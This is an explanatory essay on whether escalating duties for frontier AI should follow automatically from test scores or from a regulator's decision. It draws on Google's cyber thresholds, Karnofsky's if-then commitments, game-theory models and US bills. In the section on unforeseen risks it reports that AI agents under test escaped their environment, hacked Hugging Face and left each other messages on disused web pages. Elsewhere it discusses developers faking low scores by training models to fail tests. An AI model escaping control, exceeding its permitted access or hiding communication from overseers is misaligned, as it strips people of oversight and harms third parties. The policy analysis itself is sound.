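# Automatic versus discretionary triggering of escalating AI obligations

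## How a measured result becomes a heavier duty

Rules for advanced AI rarely impose the same duties for every system. The developer of a small model may have none, while the developer of a very capable one may have to report it, let outsiders test it, or keep it off the market. Such rules set graduated duties, which grow heavier in stages as some measured quantity rises. *Escalation* is the move from one set of duties to a heavier one, and the *trigger* is the condition or act that causes it.

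Under an *automatic trigger*, the heavier duty applies as soon as a stated result is on record, without anyone deciding that it should. Under a *discretionary trigger*, it applies only if a named person or body, such as a regulator, court, expert panel or international organisation, decides that it should. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the heavier duty follows from the result unless a party shows that it should not.

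### Warning thresholds and red lines

A *red line* is a behaviour or use of AI that a rule prohibits outright. A *warning threshold* is a level of capability, compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model) or harm, below a prohibited limit, at which extra duties begin. Writers on AI policy often don't clearly separate the two. For example, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) lists red lines and capability thresholds as related names for a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible. The difference matters for triggers because a developer that crosses a red line has to stop, while one that crosses a warning threshold may continue but takes on the extra duties.

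Whoever writes the rule also has to choose what to measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the main options. Compute is the easiest to measure, and so far more compute has tended to go with more capability. But it is only a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for risk, and a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model while catching large harmless ones. A rule could instead limit the risk itself, as aviation regulators do with the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI lacks the long record of failures needed to estimate that chance. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. In a newer variant, the developer starts from a catastrophe it wants to prevent and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable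 a route to it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, called thresholds for disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting "often imperfect but necessary".

### Google's cyber alert of 2025

In spring 2025, a Google model passed one of the company's warning thresholds. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tests its most powerful models under rules that the company wrote for itself. These rules define "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The edition then in force, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, also provided for a lower "alert threshold", which signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

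Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains the reasoning. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This assumption holds only if the gap between the two levels is at least as large as the largest gain in capability possible between rounds. When progress speeds up, Google has to lower the alert threshold or test more often.

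In the 2025 card, Google put its alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels. The glossary of Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts them only "marginally earlier". The wording doesn't show whether Google changed the actual thresholds, but a smaller buffer would be safe only with more frequent tests.

A model would reach the critical level at issue, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it could help attackers cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024. Google tested for this with challenges in reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones, and 4 of 12 hard ones, which were set at the level of an experienced security professional. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but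 not reached the critical level, and that revisions "in the next few months" might reach it. It announced a response plan of more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards, but did not withdraw the model. In May it repeated some of the cyber tests on a revised version, got similar scores, and again concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. The card reports these scores but not the score that triggers the alert, so a reader can't repeat the comparison.

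The public learned of this late. Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in late March, and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that it still had no model card, apparently breaking promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a first version on April 16 and promised a report on dangerous-capability tests soon. The May 9 version contains the alert.

Later models stayed between the alert threshold and the critical level for some time. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro met the cyber alert threshold in November 2025, and Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), records the same result after extra cyber testing prompted by the earlier alerts. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that the company could not rule out the model "approaching" the cyber critical level if it ran without safeguards, according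 to an extract reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had by then limited first access to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*.

### Five steps from test to duty

The process has five steps: someone measures, someone makes a finding, someone compares the finding with the threshold, the duty begins to apply, and the duty later ends. Company frameworks follow much the same path up to the last step. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), thresholds trigger scrutiny, assessments "inform determinations" of whether a model has reached them, and safeguards follow. The word "inform" leaves room for a human decision between the score and the safeguard, and there is similar room at every step.

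Measurement already involves choices about which tasks to use, which tools and how much computing time to give the model, and which versions to test. Under Google's current framework, a revised version of a released model gets a full new assessment only if Google believes that its added ability could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Someone also chooses the test date, and the steps that depend on the result can't begin before then.

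A score doesn't change anyone's duties until somebody with standing declares that the result is genuine and counts. That official or agreed statement is the *finding*. Google makes its own findings, which need not be a plain yes or no. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a further category, "cannot rule out", which Google uses when the evidence leaves open whether a model has reached a critical level. Google then adds safeguards accordingly. A finding can also change while the model stays the same. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis persuaded the company that it had not.

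Checking a compute measurement against a threshold is nearly arithmetic, but checking a capability result takes an inference. Google's critical level was a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, while its test produced figures like "4 of 12 hard challenges", so someone had to judge what such a score implied about the cost of an attack. In spring 2025 Google found the level unreached, reasoning that the model still failed most of the hard challenges. By November, Gemini 3 Pro was solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's benchmark of key hacking skills, and Google still found the level unreached. By then it had a harder second version, and the model completed none of its 13 challenges from start to finish. Google may well have been right both times. Testers do have to replace tests that have become too easy, and the company had also redefined the critical level in terms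 of expected harm. But nobody could have derived the second finding from the first one and the new scores.

It is generally difficult to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to do so among its open questions, and thezvi sees developers everywhere moving towards "holistic" assessment, in which a company runs many tests and then judges the results as a whole.

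A threshold can trigger a duty automatically while leaving the company discretion over what the duty involves. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google commits to analysing the risk and drawing up a response plan, and on paper this requires no further decision. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include updating the alert threshold itself. At the critical level, a model cannot be generally released until an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable, and that body may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

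A duty may end because the model has changed, because safeguards have improved, or because the rule has changed. The rule changed in the case of Google's alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not under a revised framework that Google describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless scored higher than its predecessor on one published set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. Google kept safeguards in place as a precaution. There can be good reasons for such revisions, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to update threshold values and even replace the metrics. But whoever is allowed to revise the threshold has some power to end the duty.

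"Automatic" and "discretionary" are therefore two ends of a range. A treaty might require a halt at a fixed score but let developers choose when to take the test, so a trigger that looks automatic would still involve considerable discretion. A regulator with full discretion might publish guidelines and follow them so consistently that everyone could predict its decisions.

### An invented agreement with three tiers

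The following example is invented. Several states sign an agreement on AI models with hacking ability. Its red line is the use of a model to attack hospitals or power grids. Well below that, it sets three tiers of duty, which depend on how a model does on a test of 100 hacking tasks:

| Tasks solved | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| 40 or more | Notification of all member states |
| 60 or more | Notification, and an evaluation by outside experts |
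| 80 or more | Both of these, and a halt to deployment |

An accredited laboratory runs the test and enters the score in a shared register, and that entry is the finding. A developer that has already notified the member states of an earlier model submits a new one, and the laboratory enters a score of 63.

With an automatic trigger, the developer owes the outside evaluation from the moment of the entry. No official has to sign anything, and none can waive the evaluation. The developer may think the score is misleading and may campaign to change the agreement, but it has to let the evaluators in meanwhile.

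With a discretionary trigger, the same entry goes to a panel of experts from the member states. The panel can order the evaluation, ask for a second test, or conclude that 63 is no cause for concern in a model that only a few banks use. The developer has no duty beyond notification until the panel decides, even if the panel never meets.

With a rebuttable presumption, the entry brings the duty with it, and the developer has 30 days to persuade the panel that the evaluation is unnecessary. It might show, for instance, that the test tasks had leaked into the model's training data, so that the model was remembering answers. If the developer stays silent or its evidence is weak, the evaluation goes ahead. A real agreement would have to settle whether the duty binds during those 30 days or only after them. (The EU's AI Act contains a presumption that depends on training compute.)

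The designs differ more at the top tier. Suppose the next version scores 82 while thousands of firms are already using it in a trial. The automatic trigger takes it out of service at once, whatever those firms had planned. Under the discretionary trigger, it stays in service while the panel deliberates. Under the presumption, whether it stays in service depends on the drafting point about the 30 days, which matters far more for a halt than for an evaluation.

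An agreement also needs a rule for lifting a halt, which can differ from the rule for imposing one. If the developer retrains the model and it now scores 55, the halt could end automatically when the new score is entered in the register, or only when the panel agrees. An agreement could well require a panel decision to lift a halt that was imposed automatically.

### False alarms, misses, forbearance and capture

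A *false alarm* is escalation against a system that does not pose the risk in question. In the invented agreement, this happens if the model scored 63 only because the tasks had leaked, and the evaluation goes ahead anyway. A *miss* is a failure to escalate against a system that does pose the risk. For example, the laboratory might test a dangerous model without the tools a real attacker would give it, record a score of 35, and so trigger no duty.

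*Forbearance* is a decision-maker's failure to escalate when the conditions for escalation are met. For example, the panel sees the score of 63, has no particular reason to doubt it, and still does not escalate. Forbearance and misses overlap but are not the same. If the 63 was a fluke, the panel's forbearance avoids a false alarm. The model that scored 35 was missed without any forbearance, because its case never reached the panel.

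Forbearance may result from *capture* (a regulator's habit of serving the interests of those it regulates), overwork, or fear of making an expensive mistake in public. Capture presupposes a regulator separate from the company, so the term does not fit Google's 2025 alert, where Google set the threshold, ran the tests, made the finding and chose the response. Newman and colleagues object to that arrangement and want independent bodies to help determine thresholds and monitor how close models come to them.

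Google had designed the alert threshold to be crossed early, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's falling short of the critical level doesn't by itself make the alert a false alarm. The risk was that a successor might reach the critical level before anyone tested again. According to Google's own later findings, no successor had done so by February 2026. Whether the alert was mistaken depends on how likely such a jump looked in spring 2025, which can't be determined from the published scores.

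## The case for automatic triggers

An argument from economics supports automatic triggers even when the regulator is competent, well informed and devoted to the public. This makes it better than the easier argument, which assumes that officials are slow, weak or captured.

### Plans that are best to make but not to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a government generally does worse by always choosing whatever policy is best at the time than by following a good rule. This holds even when everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its measures will do.

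One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, because dams and levees are expensive. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but people who understand how it decides will build houses anyway, and the government will then build the levees. The plan was the best one to announce, but it is no longer the best one to carry out once the houses exist. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that it can arise even when the government and citizens share the same goals and nothing unforeseen happens.

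The mathematics is short. Suppose there are two periods. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S is the welfare of society. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how people's decisions respond to policy. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government with discretion picks the π₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

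∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

This term reflects how much people's expectations of later policy change what they do now, and how much those changes matter. Discretion is harmless only if the term is zero. For AI, it would be zero only if developers ignored what a regulator will do later, or if their early choices made no difference to safety. Neither seems likely, because large developers can afford to study their regulators and some safeguards take years to build.

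Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that would be hard to change except in an emergency and simple enough that any departure from them would be obvious. They suggested, for instance, that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. The Academy traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to their research. Many of those reforms made central banks more independent but left interest rates to the bankers' judgment, so a government can commit itself without a mechanical rule.

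### A developer and a regulator

The same reasoning applies to a small game with invented numbers. A developer is about to build a model, which testers will check against a warning threshold with any safeguards switched on. Safeguards would keep the model below the threshold but lower the developer's payoff by 3. Without them, the model will cross the threshold. If the regulator then escalates, the heavier duties lower the developer's payoff by 10. Escalating raises the regulator's payoff by 3 because it reduces the danger, but lowers it by 4 because of lawsuits, political trouble and disruption to the model's users.

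| What happens | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys safeguards | −3 | Nothing to decide |
| No safeguards, regulator escalates | −10 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| No safeguards, regulator forbears | 0 | 0 |

We can solve the game by starting from the end. Once the model has crossed the threshold, the regulator gets −1 if it escalates and 0 if it forbears, so it forbears. The developer foresees this and spends nothing, because it gets −3 if it spends and 0 if it doesn't. This holds even if the regulator has announced that it would certainly escalate, because the developer can see that the regulator would still do better by forbearing.

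Now suppose that a binding rule imposes the heavier duties on any model that crosses the threshold. The developer gets −3 if it adopts the safeguards and −10 if it doesn't, so it adopts them. The model stays below the threshold, so nobody has to escalate and the regulator avoids the loss of 4.

The threat of escalation can work without being certain. If the developer puts the chance of escalation at *p*, going without safeguards costs it 10*p* on average, so it buys them whenever *p* is above 0.3. A regulator with discretion could get the same result if developers believed that it escalated more than three times in ten. A later section examines the record of how often real officials do. A binding rule also stops working if developers think there is more than a 70% chance that someone will suspend it before it takes effect, and costly rules are sometimes abandoned.

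False alarms also weaken the incentive. Suppose *q* is the probability that the test wrongly triggers escalation against a model with safeguards. Buying safeguards then costs 3 + 10*q* on average, and the developer buys them only if *p* − *q* is above 0.3. If the test is equally likely to trigger escalation with or without safeguards, the developer has no reason to buy them, even when the trigger is automatic.

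If the regulator's 4 is mostly the officials' own trouble, their interests have diverged from the public's, which is a familiar reason for forbearance. If it is instead the harm to hospitals and banks that have come to depend on the model, forbearance is the right choice for the public at the time, as with the houses in the flood plain.

The game leaves out the regulator's reputation and the safeguards' benefit to the public. A regulator that expects to face many developers might accept a loss of 1 now so that later developers believe it. Time inconsistency is a reason to commit to a good rule, but it doesn't show which rules are good. The binding rule leaves society better off only if the safeguards spare the public more than 3 in harm; below that, it makes the developer waste money.

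### If-then commitments

The best-known version of this idea in AI policy is the *if-then commitment*. A developer or regulator commits in advance that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the model will be delayed if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

Karnofsky works through one example. The "if" is a model that could advise someone with a college education but no real expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The advice would have to give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only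 where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't deploy the model, or even keep it.

Tests can't show exactly when a capability appears, so Karnofsky suggests acting when results show that it is fairly near. Google's alert thresholds have the same purpose. Karnofsky also thinks that if-then commitments could appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will come. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come can expect to do little more than testing.

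He calls the capability in the "if" part a *tripwire*. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state weapons programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
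- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating AI research and development, or dramatically accelerating it

He chose them by five criteria. There should be a plausible route from the capability to harm. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation. The potential damage should be very high, with a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the capability should be clear enough to guide the design of tests. Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon.

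Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with *limit evals*, the hardest relevant tests that could in principle be run within a year or so. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could show that. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model is dangerous, and act on it. This is close to an automatic trigger, because the developer would no longer treat doubt about the capability as a reason to wait.

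Karnofsky still leaves a great deal to judgment. He expects "judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance" to shape which commitments anyone makes, and he offers figures such as the 10% only as examples. Someone also has to decide whether a test result means that a tripwire is near, and whether the safeguards are good enough. For some tripwires, even the response is left open. If a model crossed the state hacking tripwire, the developer might first assess whether the model helped attackers more than defenders. For persuasion, he thinks the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model, so that people who break the rules gain no special advantage.

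A voluntary if-then commitment also has a weakness that the game brings out. The company that has to carry out the threat is the one that would pay the 10, so it has even more reason to forbear than the regulator, which would pay only 4. Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wanted regulation to follow. He has since become more doubtful about the commitments themselves. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky advocated the changes by which the AI developer Anthropic dropped many of its earlier commitments in 2026, and he now regards the strategy of specific commitments as a mistake. (In the 2024 paper he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

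### Speed, rivals, planning and blame

An automatic trigger removes the wait between a finding and the duty that follows from it. Over eight months in 2025, Google's models went from failing most of the hard challenges in its hacking test to solving nearly all of them. A panel that had spent those months considering the first result would have issued its order when the model was already out of date. The problem would get worse if a model crossed Karnofsky's sixth tripwire, since he thinks automated AI research could speed up progress far beyond today's pace. A panel would then have less time to deliberate, even though it had more to consider.

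However, an automatic trigger doesn't make the test or the finding come any sooner. Speed is also hard to reconcile with Kydland and Prescott's advice to make rules slow to change. Google replaced its hacking test with a harder one within those eight months, and a two-year delay on any change would have left regulators relying on the old one. As a compromise, the law could fix the duties and let experts update the test, but those experts would then hold some of the discretion that the law was supposed to remove.

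A second argument is that a fixed score applies equally to all rivals. An official with discretion might go easier on a national champion or on the firm with the best lawyers, and competitors may suspect favouritism even where there is none. Such suspicions matter because a developer that accepts burdensome safeguards alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. To address this worry, Karnofsky suggested escape clauses that would let a company drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic justified its 2026 revision mainly on similar grounds, arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down while others carried on.

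An automatic trigger would remove most of this worry if it bound every developer, but would make it worse if it bound only some. A rule based on scores alone would also treat models with equal scores alike, even when their risks differ. A model whose weights anyone can download is harder to control than one that stays on its developer's servers, because users can remove the safeguards.

Developers can also plan around a fixed trigger. A company that expects its models to reach the trigger in a few years can start hiring security staff now. Anthropic reported that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for its next level of safeguards. Planning is harder under a discretionary system because the company has to guess what officials will do as well as what its own models will do.

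Companies also have strong incentives to argue, once they have seen a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A limit set in advance makes this harder, and makes it more likely that somebody acts on the estimate. Koessler et al. support automatic triggers only in part, though. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they want such limits to inform decisions for now, not determine them.

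Finally, automatic triggers protect officials from blame. An official who halts a product that thousands of firms use will face complaints from them, while nobody can point to the disaster that the halt prevented. If a rule imposes the halt, the official can say that the rule required it. In the game, this protection reduces the 4 that the regulator loses by escalating. If half of that loss is personal trouble and the rule removes it, the regulator gains 3 and loses 2 by escalating, so it would escalate even if it were free to choose. Clear published guidelines might give some of the same protection without a binding rule.

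But automatic triggers shift the pressure to whoever makes the finding. In the invented three-tier agreement, the laboratory that must enter either 59 or 60 in the register would in effect decide whether the developer owes an outside evaluation, with far less public attention than a panel would get. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a false alarm when nobody chose to raise it.

### Aiming just below the line

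Critics reply that fixed thresholds let developers see exactly how little they have to do. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Koessler and colleagues accept that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that companies can easily disguise this because such estimates are subjective. According to GovAI, Anthropic justified revising its policy partly on the grounds that the old one gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is good evidence of the incentive, though it doesn't show that Anthropic ever hid a result.

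A developer that removes hacking skills from its model until it really does score 58 has stayed below the threshold honestly and done much of what the rule was meant to achieve. But a developer can also get a low score dishonestly, by training the model to fail the test or withholding the tools with which it performs best, and this defeats the rule.

Suppose a developer in the game can fake a low score at a cost of 1, while safeguards cost 3. It cheats, and the automatic trigger achieves nothing. Now suppose that a developer that gets caught faces escalation, which costs it 10, and a fine of another 10. The expected cost of cheating is then 1 plus 20 times the chance of getting caught, so safeguards are cheaper if that chance is above one in ten. An automatic trigger therefore needs outside testers and real penalties to deter cheating, but the testers don't have to catch every cheat.

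Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require more assessors, including some from outside. They also suggest having companies split a risk into stages and give each stage to different people. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it.

The wide gap between a warning threshold and the prohibited limit also helps. In the hypothetical agreement, a developer that holds its model at 59 avoids an outside evaluation, but the model is still far from the halt at 80. This argument is much weaker at the top tier, where a model at 79 is about as dangerous as one at 80 but its developer avoids a halt.

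Discretion wouldn't remove the incentive, because a developer that wants to influence a panel has good reason to slant the evidence it submits. But a panel that saw one model after another score exactly 59 could become suspicious and order an evaluation anyway. Under a purely automatic trigger, nobody could order one until someone rewrote the rule.

### Sharp steps in duties

The other objection is that a small difference in score can bring a large difference in duties. A model that solves 60 tasks instead of 59 is hardly more dangerous, and the extra task may have been luck. Imposing an outside evaluation because of one task seems disproportionate, and a halt would be much harder to justify.

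Adding more thresholds makes each step smaller. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries use two. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Somebody has to judge what counts as grossly more, so this rule reintroduces some discretion.

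The steps also should not be too small. In the game, escalation costs the developer 10, which is enough to make it buy safeguards but also means it can gain up to 10 by cheating. If the rule instead had five steps that cost 2 each, the developer would gain little by cheating at any single step, but safeguards that cost 3 would be worth buying only if they prevented at least two steps. The best step is probably the smallest one that still costs clearly more than the safeguards it is meant to encourage.

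The strength of this objection also depends on the duty imposed. If the early steps require only notification or further testing, a false alarm wastes some staff time. The objection is much stronger against an automatic halt. But discretionary triggers share this problem, because a panel that orders a halt imposes the same sharp step, and does so at a score that nobody could have predicted.

### A survey of experts

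Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, asked experts about many of these points. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were other AI researchers. In all, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and since every question was optional, some statements drew only 112 answers. These average ratings bear most directly on automatic triggers:

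| Statement, in short | Average |
|---|---|
| Outside actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| A company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
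| A company that exceeds a capability threshold and lacks adequate safeguards should pause | 0.83 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

The experts evidently expected companies to game the thresholds and wanted outsiders to check for it. But these are opinions, and the survey did not measure how often companies aim just below a threshold.

The last row comes closest to a verdict on automatic triggers. On average, the experts neither agreed nor disagreed with strict rules, such as one barring deployment of any system that exceeds the threshold. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates, since the question concerned limits on the estimated probability and severity of harm, which are especially hard to measure. The experts favoured firmer consequences for capability thresholds, including a pause if safeguards were inadequate.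 But their opinions on whether capability thresholds should determine a pause in development varied more than on almost any other statement.

Compute thresholds, the easiest to apply automatically, divided the experts by sector. Experts from outside the private sector tended to agree that these thresholds should identify systems for closer scrutiny, averaging 0.79, while those from the private sector averaged −0.17. The private-sector experts may better understand how poorly compute tracks risk, or they may have been concerned that their employers would have to pay for the scrutiny.

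## The case for leaving escalation to a decision-maker

The experts' indecision about strict rules fits an older argument in law and economics. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow asked when lawmakers should specify in advance what the law requires, and when they should leave that to whoever judges the case. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit is a *rule*, because a court only has to establish how fast the driver was going. A ban on driving at "excessive" speed is a *standard*, because the court also has to decide which speeds are excessive. An automatic trigger is a rule in this sense, and most discretionary triggers are standards.

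### When a rule is worth writing

Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem before any case has come up. Standards cost more to apply, because officials, courts and companies have to work out what they mean each time. Let Fᵣ and Fₛ be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, and cᵣ and cₛ the costs of applying each to one case. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when

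n(cₛ − cᵣ) > Fᵣ − Fₛ

Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise rule for AI models costs $5 million to write and $50,000 to apply to each model, while a vague standard costs $500,000 to write and $500,000 to apply to each model. The rule costs $4.5 million more to write but saves $450,000 per model, so it breaks even at ten models.

Frontier AI seems to offer few occasions to apply a rule. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, would fall only on developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Only a handful of companies can be that large. Rules about AI also go out of date quickly. Google replaced its hacking test within eight months, and a rule that relied on the first version might have needed rewriting before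 it had been used enough to justify the work of writing it. However, Kaplow counted every occasion on which somebody has to work out what the law requires, not only disputes that reach an official, and a developer may check many versions of a model against a threshold before it submits one.

Kaplow's argument also depends on how alike the cases are. Notifications are much the same from one model to the next, and lawmakers have used rules to decide who owes them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft and recent state laws largely agree in defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Halts are rare, and each one depends on who is using the model and what they could use instead. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours rules for light early duties such as notification, and standards for heavy later ones such as halts.

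This comparison assumes that officials will apply a standard when a case calls for it, which Kydland and Prescott's argument gives us reason to doubt. But it does suggest that lawmakers could start with a standard, let the first few decisions serve as precedents, and turn them into a rule after seeing some real cases.

### Risks that nobody listed

A rule covers only the dangers people foresaw when they wrote it. Karnofsky's six tripwires of 2024 include hacking, but he described it as something a model helps people do. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Several AI agents (programs that act without constant supervision) worked together and left each other messages on disused web pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. A test of hacking skill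 might have shown that the models could do this, but not that they would do it unasked.

Lawmakers ran into the same difficulty that month. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down a model after certain incidents, but it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means simulating attacks to find flaws). The text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which came out of a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the new power. The Secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't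 define "other structured testing", so a court might well side with the company.

Elsewhere the bill is broad enough to cover incidents its drafters did not foresee. One kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this covers a customer service program that gives refunds against its instructions. Such a broad definition is tolerable only because the Secretary may decide not to act. If the shutdown were automatic, the drafters would have to narrow the definition, and the bill would then miss some unforeseen incidents.

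A proxy can also become a worse measure of the risk it stands for. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models above the 10²⁶ compute threshold, but it includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill instead covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If those prices halve, a new model could be as powerful as one the bill covers today and still fall below the threshold.

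A regulator with discretion over individual models could act straight away on a small model that turned out to be dangerous. Laws that use fixed thresholds can also provide for updates, but officials' powers to make them vary. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to revise its definitions every year. SB 53 has California's Department of Technology recommend changes every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), but the legislature has to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official increase its compute and spending thresholds, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the official could release more models from the duties but couldn't bring in a dangerous small one.

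Discretion also lets the decision-maker choose the response. Lieu's bill lists measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. In the invented three-tier agreement, when the model scores 82, every firm in the trial loses access to it at once. A panel with discretion could have cut off anonymous users that day and given hospitals a week to switch.

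### Somebody to answer for the order

A halt can destroy much of a product's value and disrupt everyone who relies on it. Courts generally expect a public body that imposes such harm to give its reasons and hear the company. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the hearing the Constitution requires depends on what the private party stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and what the government has at stake. In an emergency the hearing may come after the action, as in 1908, when the Court let Chicago officials destroy spoiled food before its owner could challenge them in court.

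Under an automatic trigger, a developer could still get a hearing on whether its score was genuine. But it could not argue that 80 was the wrong threshold or that its model was harmless despite the score, and no official would have to defend the halt on its merits. Supporters of automatic triggers see this as protection from blame, while supporters of discretion object that users who lose a harmless model have nobody to ask for an explanation.

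Discretion can lack this safeguard too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 and access returned the next day. An executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any intention of creating mandatory licences for AI models, but the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the export controls and other steps together amounted to a licensing regime. Commerce showed it could act fast, but it used a law meant for exports, and in practice the restriction also fell on Americans.

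### Regulator, court, panel or politician

The argument for a decision-maker is incomplete until somebody says who it should be. The main candidates have different strengths:

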